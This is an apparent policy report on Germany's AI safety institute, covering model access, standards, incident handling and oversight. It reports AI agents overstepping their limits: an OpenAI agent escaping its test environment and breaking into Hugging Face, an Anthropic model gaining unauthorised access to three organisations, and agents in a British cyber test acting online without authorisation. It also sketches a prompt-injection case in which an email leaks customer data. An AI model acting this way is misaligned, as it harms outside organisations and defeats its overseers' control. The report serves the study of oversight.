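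The law may have sped up ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but this is hard to show. ENISA received both models after the AI Office's powers began, and a Commission spokesman had warned in May that the EU would ensure access to Mythos once they did. Yet Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the powers began, and OpenAI's offer was older still. The Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Nobody has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, which matters because a model can look much less dangerous with its safeguards on.

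There is also no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92 to force a developer to hand over a model. So far it has used its powers only to request information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that by 26 August the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in America, Europe and Asia.

The power to demand documents can matter, however. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's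 *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The Office could insist on more, whereas the British institute could only have asked again.

Compulsion also has limits. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and Fortune (2026) put the planned expansion at 38 people. Both numbers are far below the British institute's staff count.

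Whether a company grants access freely or is forced to, the tester may still depend on the company's ideas about safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers still largely decide what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a shared public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Hungary wants to go further and station EU safety teams inside the companies.

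The threat of a fine can make a company give testers access to a model, but it is less effective at getting the company's engineers to help them. Testers who want to find the limits of a model's abilities often need advice on how to run it, a version without safeguards and quick answers when something breaks. A company that cooperates only under threat can comply with an order and still weaken the test by giving as little of this help as possible. This is the best remaining argument for a separate, non-regulatory institute, and it applies even where a regulator has full legal powers to test models.

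### What voluntary access costs

Under a voluntary arrangement, which either side can leave, the developer and the institute agree on which version of a model the testers will see, for how long, and under what confidentiality rules. In return, the developer normally learns the results before the public does and can fix some weaknesses before release.

The freedom to walk away benefits the developer much more than the institute. Wählisch warns that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may put its own future access at risk. He adds that companies can mention government testing in their reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the institute thought the response adequate. The institute's involvement then reassures the public even if its findings are worrying.

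Developers can also choose which models to share. Suppose three of ten new models have a serious problem, and developers hold back two of those three. The institute would test eight models, find a problem in one, and report a rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. Better testing would not correct this error, because the institute never receives the missing models.

An institute can protect itself without giving up much if it settles a few terms before the first test. It could reserve the right to publish its own summary whenever a company cites its work. It could also regularly publish a list of the models it asked for, the access it received and the number of days it had. The list would reveal no trade secrets, and it would at least let ministers and the press see when a company refused. Germany, which has announced no agreement with any developer, can still write these terms into its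 first one. But a new institute has little to bargain with, so it might ask for them together with France or other European partners.

### Private examiners inside the companies

By the end of 2026, developers had begun to give private evaluators much more access than a pre-release test provides. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

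OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements cover things that a short test can't. An examiner who works inside a company for months can watch how it trains a model, how its staff use the model before release and whether a promised safeguard exists. The Hugging Face break-in showed why this matters, since it happened during an internal evaluation, before any outside institute would normally have been involved. METR investigated that incident too, and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated from one another.

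Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Both are present daily, but they differ in authority. A bank examiner works for the state, has a legal right to see the books and can set off an enforcement case, while METR's staff are there because the company allows it. Bank supervision is also evidence against the idea that only non-regulators can learn a company's secrets. Banks tell their supervisors a great deal, partly because they have to and partly because strict secrecy rules cover the information they share.

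A national institute would struggle to match this access and perhaps shouldn't try, but it has other advantages over private evaluators. It can use classified knowledge about weapons and attack methods, which the state is unlikely to share widely with a foreign nonprofit. It can also concentrate on German vulnerabilities. Unlike METR, it is accountable to the Bundestag, which can question its director.

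A public institute would also provide a check on the private evaluators. METR works inside two of the leading developers, so a danger that its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. A public institute with other methods would have a better chance of catching it. Even without access to the developers, its staff could read the private reports closely. Wählisch suggests that DE-AISI could advise German authorities on how to challenge assessments by companies and foreign institutes, and the same skill would apply to private evaluators' reports.

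As a more immediate step, DE-AISI could ask Anthropic and OpenAI for the unredacted reports under an information barrier. A company may have good reason to hide the details of a cyberattack from the public, but that reason is much weaker for withholding them from a government agency that already protects classified material. The BSI already has the secure rooms needed to read the reports.

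## How do the institute's findings reach technical standards, companies and researchers?

An institute may have to keep its report on a company's unreleased model confidential, but it can usually publish the method it used to test the model. Other laboratories can then repeat the test, and buyers can ask their suppliers for the result. But experts from many countries may need years to agree on a method, while companies facing a new kind of attack need advice within days. DE-AISI, the German institute, therefore needs more than one way to share its findings.

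### How a test becomes a standard

A standard begins with a proposal. If the members of a standards body accept it, a working group of experts from companies, universities, public agencies and other organisations writes a draft. The public comments on it, the national standards bodies vote, and the standards body publishes the text. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC share an AI committee, JTC 21.

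If the standard supports an EU law, the European Commission first asks the standards bodies to write it. After publication, the Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The main benefit for manufacturers is legal certainty, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*.

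The first AI Act standard to get through all these steps was EN 18286, which covers how providers of high-risk AI systems should manage quality. High-risk systems include those that companies use in hiring or in running critical infrastructure.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry on the draft |
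| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The request and deadline come from a presentation published by the Council of the EU, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took 41 months, 29 of them before the public enquiry began.

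Much of that time goes into reaching agreement. Each participating country had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner organisations of JTC 21, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment. The working group then has to deal with the comments. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that JTC 21 set strict time limits for this stage.

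In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC also decided that they can publish the standard without a second, formal vote if the public enquiry ends with a positive vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A mistake that someone spots during the enquiry can therefore still end up in the published text. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the date that vote closed.

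Most of the other AI Act standards are still drafts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

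Who writes these texts is also disputed. A non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough openness. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. But she still asked the Commission to do more about transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

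For an AI safety institute, the subject of these standards is a bigger obstacle than their slowness. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, and a test of whether a frontier model can attack a company's network doesn't obviously belong in any of the standards. Even the draft on cybersecurity sets out specifications for AI systems, not ways to measure how well a model can break into other people's systems.

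### Three ways to involve the institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help with international standards because they employ technical experts, have the authority of government and already work with one another. It compares three models of cooperation.

One option is for the institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul documents to write common standards through their international network. A small group with similar values could work quickly and might even agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. But China and other countries outside the group might reject the results, and the traditional standards bodies might resist losing their position. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

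**The United States and China.** The American institute and a Chinese counterpart would negotiate trust-building standards, such as rules for responding to incidents, with or without the other Seoul signatories. Standards that both countries support would probably spread. But the talks would mostly leave out companies, civil society and the rest of the world. American officials also distrust China's role in international standards, and China may not want to join a forum full of American allies.

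**ISO.** The institutes would work through the AI committee that ISO already runs with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. Each country has one representative in ISO, usually its standards body, so an institute would advise that body and might get one of its experts nominated to a working group. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating countries, 31 published AI standards and 35 in development. The committee is slow and usually revises a standard only every five years, and ISO and the IEC charge for most of their texts.

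| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| ISO | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

These ratings are Fort's. ISO gets a low mark for expertise because the committee's members are mostly generalists who depend on what companies tell them. An institute that advised its national delegation would improve the committee's expertise. Fort also thinks the models can run side by side, so allied institutes could develop a method first and submit it to ISO later.

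Events since 2024 have favoured parts of the first two models. The international network's joint guidance of July 2026 comes close to the allied model, but it covers how to measure AI systems, not how much danger is acceptable. Common thresholds look less likely now that the American centre's mission includes opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad. The planned channel between the American and Chinese governments covers incidents, the subject Fort suggested for those two countries, but it is unclear what either country's institute will contribute.

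Several institutes already write texts that standards committees could use, such as the American centre's guidelines and the Japanese institute's guides. Araujo and colleagues distinguish this lighter work from the role of the EU AI Office, whose standards feed directly into regulation. Britain's institute had no mandate for standards when Fort wrote, although its tests were among the most useful material for writing them.

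### Should Germany's institute write standards?

The three German proposals differ on the institute's role in standards. Fox and Leicht, of the Kira Center, would limit its work on safety standards to technical research, so that it doesn't duplicate the work of standards bodies and regulators. Bitkom wants it to take an active part in international standards, including at ISO, and in shared safety benchmarks. It expects this to produce approaches that work across borders and don't hold back innovation. Kevin Baum, quoted by CERTAIN, puts standardisation first in his list of interfaces but doesn't describe what that interface would do.

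Germany already has an organisation that runs the standards process, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Under its contract with the federal government, DIN is the recognised national standards body and represents Germany in non-governmental international standards bodies. In return, DIN promised to give priority to projects in the public interest and to make sure that less powerful groups can take part (DIN, 2019). DE-AISI therefore does not need to organise committees or publish its own standards. It could ask the government to argue that a test of dangerous AI abilities is in the public interest and should get priority.

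DIN and DKE, the German body for electrical standards, have a joint AI committee that follows the work of JTC 21 and ISO. They also drew up the German standardisation roadmap for AI, which covers nine topics, including security, testing, medicine and mobility. In a follow-up brochure, DIN counts 122 needs for action, 88 of them addressed to standards bodies. The roadmap's second edition dates from 2022, so it probably offers little on today's frontier models. DE-AISI could usefully start by telling the joint committee what is missing.

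DIN seems to want this kind of help. In a paper in parliament's lobby register, it asks for stronger federal participation in standards and steering committees, and for more support in turning research results into standards. DIN has therefore requested part of what Kira feared would be duplication. But it would probably object if the institute set up a parallel system. In *Standardisation for the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), DIN argued that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, should obtain technical content through the existing European standards system.

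The sensible compromise is for DE-AISI to do the research and send one or two experts to the joint committee, while DIN runs the process. This avoids the duplication that concerns Kira without leaving a good test unused. People who built a test know why they chose a particular threshold, and committee members who have only read the paper may concede it in negotiations. But if two of 30 specialists each spent a quarter of their time on standards for three years, the institute would give up a year and a half of skilled work. It could spare that time for one or two important methods, but not for all 88 items on the roadmap.

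### Companies that use AI but don't build it

Most German companies buy products that contain frontier models but will never train one themselves. They may also face attackers who use these models. The promised "structured transfer" of security findings would have to cover both the products and the attacks.

The information a company needs depends on the finding. Suppose DE-AISI discovers that a hidden instruction in an email can make a popular AI assistant reveal customer data. A pump manufacturer that uses the assistant to answer emails needs to know which versions are affected, which function to switch off and when a fix will be available. It has little use for a success rate or a description of the experiment. If the institute instead finds that models can now attack poorly protected networks much faster, the manufacturer needs to be told to install security updates within days instead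 of weeks and to check its backups.

The BSI is the obvious body to send both messages. Britain's institute likewise left the public advice on Mythos to the NCSC. The national institute's job is to give the BSI's writers results they can turn into instructions, and to answer their questions.

Bitkom is an association of companies, but surprisingly, its proposal doesn't list companies among the readers of the regular situation reports it wants. The reports would go to the digital, interior and defence ministries, the Chancellery, the National Security Council and other departments. They may contain secrets, so companies can't simply get a copy. A short public version, written at the same time as the full report, would solve most of the problem.

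The BSI can also turn test methods into practical requirements without waiting for a standards body. In July 2026 it published a draft of A5, a framework for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The IT security consultancy usd writes in *A5* (2026) that the framework is for organisations that develop, run or oversee AI, and should help them assess risks and meet legal requirements. The comment period closed on 31 August, the day DE-AISI opened.

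The BSI can revise such a framework much faster than 39 countries can revise an ISO standard. But the framework could give companies another set of questions to answer. A provider of a high-risk system may have to follow EN 18286, answer an auditor who uses A5, and fill in a customer's security questionnaire. The BSI could limit the extra work by listing which A5 requirements a company already meets by following EN 18286.

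Smaller firms need help from organisations they already know. A carpenter with 12 employees won't read a warning from an AI institute, but may read a newsletter from the local chamber or hear from the company that maintains the office computers. To reach these firms, the institute would find a list of a few hundred IT service providers more useful than a new portal.

### Joint work with research centres

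Germany funds six AI competence centres (DFKI and five at universities) and has CISPA for information security. These centres could repeat the institute's experiments, develop new tests and train its future staff. The BSI's office in Saarbrücken already works beside some of them. Kühn says the office also wants to build a wider network and help shape AI security in Germany and Europe.

Secondments would make good use of this. A researcher could work at the institute for a year, or two days a week, while keeping their university post. The institute would get scarce skills without a long recruitment process, and the university would get back someone who had tested models it could not otherwise access.

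The main difficulty is publication, because researchers build their careers on published papers and the institute may have to hold back anything that helps an attacker. A doctoral student who spends two years on a secret project could end up with nothing to submit. The partners should therefore agree at the start which parts are public. They should also give the institute a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object to a paper, because the best researchers would stay away if it could delay publication indefinitely.

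Competition for staff is harder to avoid. Germany gains expertise if the leading specialists Bitkom wants for DE-AISI come from abroad or from companies. But if the institute hires two of the three people at a public research centre who can test frontier models, Germany has mostly moved experts from one public employer to another, and the centre may no longer be able to check the institute's results.

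Germany would also gain little from Bitkom's €75 million a year if the government took it from existing research programmes. Bitkom says the institute's research mandate must be clearly separate from those of existing centres. A practical way to do this would be to let only the institute do work that needs unreleased models or classified information, and to pay the research centres to do most of the rest.

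### Two institutes with almost the same name

The new German AI Safety and Security Institute has almost the same name as the existing Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). An outsider looking for one could easily contact the other, especially as one of the DLR institute's two sites is in Sankt Augustin, next to Bonn, where the BSI has its headquarters.

The two institutes have similar names but do different work. According to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, its researchers concentrate on AI in transport, energy, aerospace and industry. They study, for example, how an automated vehicle perceives its surroundings, how to approve an AI system that keeps learning after it is sold, and how companies can exchange sensitive data securely. They draw on DLR's decades of experience in certifying safety-critical systems. DE-AISI, by contrast, focuses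 on general-purpose models.

In GAO's terms this is overlap, and there is no evidence yet of duplication. Both institutes deal with accidents as well as attacks, and both have an interest in standards. They would duplicate each other's work if, for instance, both developed a test of how easily an attacker can manipulate the language model in a train's control centre. The risk of duplication will grow as companies build frontier models into vehicles and power grids, because the same models will then fall within both institutes' remits.

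DLR's institute could be more useful as a partner than as a rival. It knows how engineers prove that a railway or aircraft system is safe enough, which few specialists in language models have had to do. DE-AISI could contribute its knowledge of how language models fail. The two could also publish a joint list of projects, as Japan's institute does with its partners.

The names need a separate remedy. Consistently using DE-AISI's official name, AISI Deutschland, would help a little. Each institute could also explain on its website what the other does. Most importantly, both need a rule for misdirected messages. They could promise to forward reports of dangerous flaws the same day, so that a security researcher who writes to the wrong address in Sankt Augustin does not face a long delay.

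### The path of one cyber test

Suppose DE-AISI wants a standard test of whether an AI model can break into the network of a municipal utility. The British institute's simulated networks had no defenders, so the German testers add some. The work could pass through these hands:

| Step | Who does it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test | DE-AISI's testers, with advice from a utility | A public description of the method, with the simulated network itself kept secret |
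| Repeat it | CISPA or a foreign institute | A report on whether the results agree |
| Agree on a first text | DIN, with developers, security firms, utilities and researchers | A short German specification |
| Take it abroad | The joint committee of DIN and DKE, with an expert from DE-AISI | A proposal to ISO, then a draft for comment and voting |
| Use it | Developers, the BSI and utilities | Published results, advice and requirements for suppliers |

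For a second laboratory to repeat a test, the description has to specify the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range shrinks to about 40% to 60%. More attempts take more computing time, so developers and testers may disagree about how many to require. The description also has to specify which tools the model may use, whether its safeguards are on and how much help it gets from people.

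DIN is a better place to start than the European committee. ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the public enquiries on the requested standards ended and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments. A test for frontier models would probably have to wait. DIN's IT committee also develops documents that need agreement from a smaller group, according to DIN's *NIA Jahresbericht 2025*.

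At the comment stage, anyone can read the draft standard free of charge on DIN's website and has at least 60 days to comment, according to DGUV Forum's *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz*. A utility might point out that no real control room works like the simulated one, and a developer might argue that the scoring makes its model look too dangerous. The expert from DE-AISI has to distinguish objections that would improve the test from those that would only make it easier to pass.

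If standardising the test took as long as EN 18286 took from request to adoption, a proposal made when DE-AISI opened would become a standard in autumn 2029. By then the simulated network would long have been too easy for the best models, as the British ones became for Mythos within weeks. The standard should therefore specify how to build, run and report such a test, and the institute should replace the network every few months.

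Following the finished standard would not give a developer presumed compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission has not requested the standard. Companies would still have reasons to use it. A utility buying an AI agent could require the supplier to publish results in the standard form, and the BSI could refer to the method in A5. The utility could also run the attack against a copy of its own network to see whether its defenders notice.

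## Who has to act when the institute finds a danger?

An AI safety institute usually can't stop a dangerous model that is due for release in three weeks. A standard can't either, though it can spread a test method. Wählisch warned in September 2026 that without a formal route from evaluation to action, Germany's institute could produce "technically impressive research that leads to zero changes". He wants the government to decide which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, BNetzA and the EU AI Office have to get involved, and when the public should be told about a danger.

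At worst, the institute's findings lead to no changes. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the British institute's pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and a developer has its own reasons to repair a safeguard that criminals could get around. A formal route for acting on a finding matters more when the developer disputes it, or when somebody else, such as a bank, has to act.

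Britain has not created such a route in three years. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. That works for a bank's chatbot but not for an unreleased model, which has no users yet.

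The government's position has since softened a little. ITPro's *Reports* quotes the AI minister as willing to consider regulation that would force companies to test models before deployment. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British rules.

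For now, the institute relies on persuasion and good contacts. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Few public laboratories can do that, but a letter does not oblige anyone to respond.

### A model that can attack a bank

Suppose an American developer lets DE-AISI test an unreleased model three weeks before its launch. The testers find that it can break into a program that many German banks use to process payments. The program's manufacturer can repair the flaw, but the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws is a separate danger, which only the developer can limit.

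The German system is fairly well set up to deal with the flaw. The BSI is part of the institute, so it would learn of the flaw at once. Under the BSI Act, it can warn the affected companies and demand technical information from the manufacturer. BaFin, the financial supervisor, can press banks to install the fix. DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, already requires banks to manage such risks. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly, so it would need the warning too.

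The model's ability is much harder to deal with. Under KI-MIG, BNetzA supervises only AI systems, and the model isn't yet part of any product on the German market. BaFin could act against an unsafe AI assistant that a bank uses. Under the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the bank would have to comply even while it appealed. But BaFin has no such power over a model that a criminal might use against the bank.

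The EU AI Office can restrict a general-purpose model, but it is unclear how far its powers reach before release. It may also be too slow, because it has four months to answer BNetzA's requests about developers' own AI systems. The AI minister told Parliament that, in the British institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that pace, the tasks would become about 74% longer in four months (2^(4/5) ≈ 1.74), and the model would have been on sale for most of that time.

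That leaves the National Security Council, which could decide that the chancellor should call the developer or the American government but can't give orders to an American company. Die Zeit reports that the council also decided in June to review Germany's laws on emergency supplies and preparedness. Those laws might help if payments failed, but they wouldn't delay the model's release.

| Body | What it can do about the finding | Legal basis | Duty to answer DE-AISI |
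|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Improve safeguards, limit or delay the release | Access agreement, AI Act | Only if the agreement includes one |
| BSI | Warn banks and work with the manufacturer on a repair | BSI Act | None in law, though it belongs to the institute |
| BNetzA | Check AI systems on the market, ask the Commission to act on a model | KI-MIG, AI Act | None |
| BaFin | Make banks reduce the risk, supervise the AI they use | Banking law, DORA, KI-MIG | None |
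| EU AI Office | Evaluate or restrict a model, demand corrections | AI Act | None, though it must answer certain requests from BNetzA |
| National Security Council | Agree on a joint response | The government's own rules of procedure | None |

The last column is nearly empty because the government founded DE-AISI without a law, and KI-MIG doesn't mention it. KI-MIG requires the supervisory authorities to tell one another about findings that may matter for their work. BNetzA might therefore have to inform BaFin, but BaFin wouldn't generally have to reply. Some of the law's reporting routes are roundabout. A supervisor that finds an unlawful AI system with effects beyond Germany has to inform the Commission and other member states through the federal institute for occupational safety, even if the warning is about a bank.

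Passing the finding from one office to the next would waste most of the time available. If each of five bodies took three working days to check the report and forward it, the last would finish after 15 working days, just as the model came out. If DE-AISI told all five at once, each could finish within three days. Sharing the finding more widely makes a leak more likely, so the institute could tell all five that the danger exists but give the technical details only to the BSI and the manufacturer.

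### Which existing procedures could Germany borrow?

Security researchers handle software flaws through a well-tested procedure called **coordinated disclosure**. The finder tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to repair the flaw and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on the manufacturer because the finder will publish even if the manufacturer does nothing. In Germany, the BSI already coordinates such disclosures.

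This procedure would work well for the payment program but poorly for the model. The developer can't remove a general skill at writing attacks the way it would fix a line of code. Publishing the details might also teach criminals how to bring out the skill in other models. And if the institute threatened to publish, it could lose its access.

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents:

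- **High-risk systems under the AI Act:** Providers report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, so this duty probably has little effect yet.
- **Frontier models under the AI Act:** Developers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.
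- **California's SB 53:** Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

None of these duties would clearly apply to the bank finding, because nobody has attacked a bank yet. They mostly begin after something has gone wrong, but an institute exists mainly to find dangers before then. Another rule in SB 53 comes closer. It requires large developers to give the emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

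The nearest European equivalent is the "qualified alert" in the AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send one to the AI Office, with reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. DE-AISI could ask the panel to consider its evidence. KI-MIG already lets German supervisors call on the panel's experts, so the institute could build on that contact.

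### What would a written procedure contain?

Germany could settle most of this in a few pages. The levels and deadlines below are only illustrative, and experience would soon show which are wrong.

| Severity | Example | Who hears first | Reply due | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers are using the flaw, or a model that can exploit it comes out within weeks | Developer, manufacturer, BSI and BaFin together, with notice to the Chancellery | 24 hours | At once if attacks have begun, otherwise after the repair |
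| Serious | The model can exploit the flaw, but its release is months away | Developer, manufacturer and BSI | Five working days | After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest |
| Moderate | The model saves skilled attackers some time | Developer and BSI | 30 days | In the next regular report |

The testers should set each warning's severity level, because they know the evidence best. A recipient could dispute the level but would have to treat the warning as urgent until the dispute is settled. This gives testers a reason to exaggerate, so a later review should check how many "critical" findings deserved the label. If most of them didn't, BaFin's staff will stop treating the warnings as urgent.

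Each recipient should be a staffed post with a deputy, since a finding may arrive while someone is on holiday. Under KI-MIG, supervisory authorities have to give BNetzA the details of a contact person and a substitute, and report any change immediately. DE-AISI could ask every body in the table for the same.

A reply would have to state what the recipient will do and by when, or why it won't act. If the recipient doesn't reply, the case should move up to the next level of government. This would differ from KI-MIG's rule for companies that want to test a high-risk AI system in real conditions, which treats the test as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days.

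Telling the public is mostly a question of timing. A warning before the repair may help attackers, but once attackers are using the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps the banks' customers from learning about it. The 90-day limit would apply to the software flaw. The institute could publish a short assessment of the model's general ability on the day of release, without the instructions that elicited it.

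Disputes between agencies also need to be settled quickly. The single lead ministry proposed in Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) could decide within a day which agency has to act, and the National Security Council could take over if ministers still disagreed. A second laboratory could repeat the test while the agencies take precautions that are easy to reverse. Neither the ministry nor the council should decide whether the test was correct.

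The federal government could impose such deadlines on most of its own agencies, but not on the European Central Bank or the AI Office, so DE-AISI would need separate agreements with them. The developer's deadline should be set in the access agreement, before anyone knows what the test will find. If the British institute shared the finding in confidence, Germany would also need permission to pass it on, which is easier to arrange in advance. Any rule on sharing a developer's secrets would have to be compatible with the information barrier between testers and regulators.

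### Who oversees the overseer?

On 28 July 2026 the British institute discovered that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised actions online. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff contained the incident within about an hour. The institute notified affected parties, disclosed it in August and found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the behaviour only three days later.

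Narayan told Parliament that the security practices recommended by the NCSC and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The NCSC did not publish its practical advice on deploying AI agents until August, so the institute may not have had all of it in July. Still, the institute, which advises others on AI security, had not followed enough good security practice in its own laboratory.

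The institute found the problem, judged how serious it was, investigated it and wrote the public account. Its openness is a good sign, but a less candid organisation could have disclosed much less. Even if Britain copied the reporting duties in the AI Act and SB 53, they wouldn't prevent this, because they apply to companies and not to public testers.

The institute said in August that METR would review the incident, though they were still working out the scope. METR has the right skills, but it also works inside companies whose models the institute tests. The NCSC helped strengthen the test environment. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests and by 1 October was able to resume most testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency such as the NCSC can judge whether a test is secure, but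 somebody also has to ask whether the result is worth the remaining risk.

Parliament had to push for answers. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to ask the minister which reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the chair of the business committee complained that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The request was for an inquiry into AI and work and probably predated the incident, so the delay doesn't suggest a cover-up, but it's a poor record for a body that may expect developers to answer its questions within days.

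The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October. The committee's new inquiry will look at how companies handle safety testing and incident reporting, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team for incidents with AI agents. If that team is separate from the institute, it could investigate the institute's accidents as well as the companies'.

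Germany has a harder problem because the BSI, the natural investigator, belongs to DE-AISI and would be examining its own work. CISPA or the French institute could do the technical review instead and report to a Bundestag committee. Wählisch recommends an independent process for serious incidents and thinks the institute should face the same scrutiny as the companies it tests. DE-AISI could, for example, hold itself to the deadlines it sets for developers.

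KI-MIG also offers a precedent for regular oversight. It creates an independent chamber within BNetzA to supervise AI in sensitive areas such as policing and border control. The chamber must report to the Bundestag on its work by 31 March each year. DE-AISI has no comparable duty under that law, although a ministry could introduce one at any time.

### How can anyone tell whether it works?

Wählisch would track whether an evaluation led a company to alter its model, helped an authority prevent an incident, improved the defences of critical infrastructure or produced tools that others adopted. The number of reports is the easiest measure to collect but one of the least useful, because an institute can raise it by splitting one study into two, and an ignored report counts as much as one that protects a hundred banks.

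Changes by developers are the most direct evidence of the institute's effect, but it shouldn't take credit for repairs the developer would have made anyway. Suppose the institute reports 20 weaknesses in a model and the developer already knew about 12. At most eight were the institute's discoveries. Because the developer has an interest in claiming it knew about all 20, it could deposit a sealed list of known problems before the test begins. The list would still miss some of the institute's effect, because pressure from the institute may have persuaded the developer to repair a known problem it would otherwise have left alone.

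Prevented incidents are almost impossible to count, but the institute could measure preparation, for example the share of affected banks that installed the repair before the first known attack. A high share would show that the warning reached people who could use it, though it wouldn't prove that an attack would otherwise have succeeded.

Tool adoption is easier to verify, because outsiders choose the tools freely and often say so in public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world use the British institute's evaluation tools. That is an achievement for a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that the institute works as a hub, since a nonprofit can download a program without the institute having connected any two agencies.

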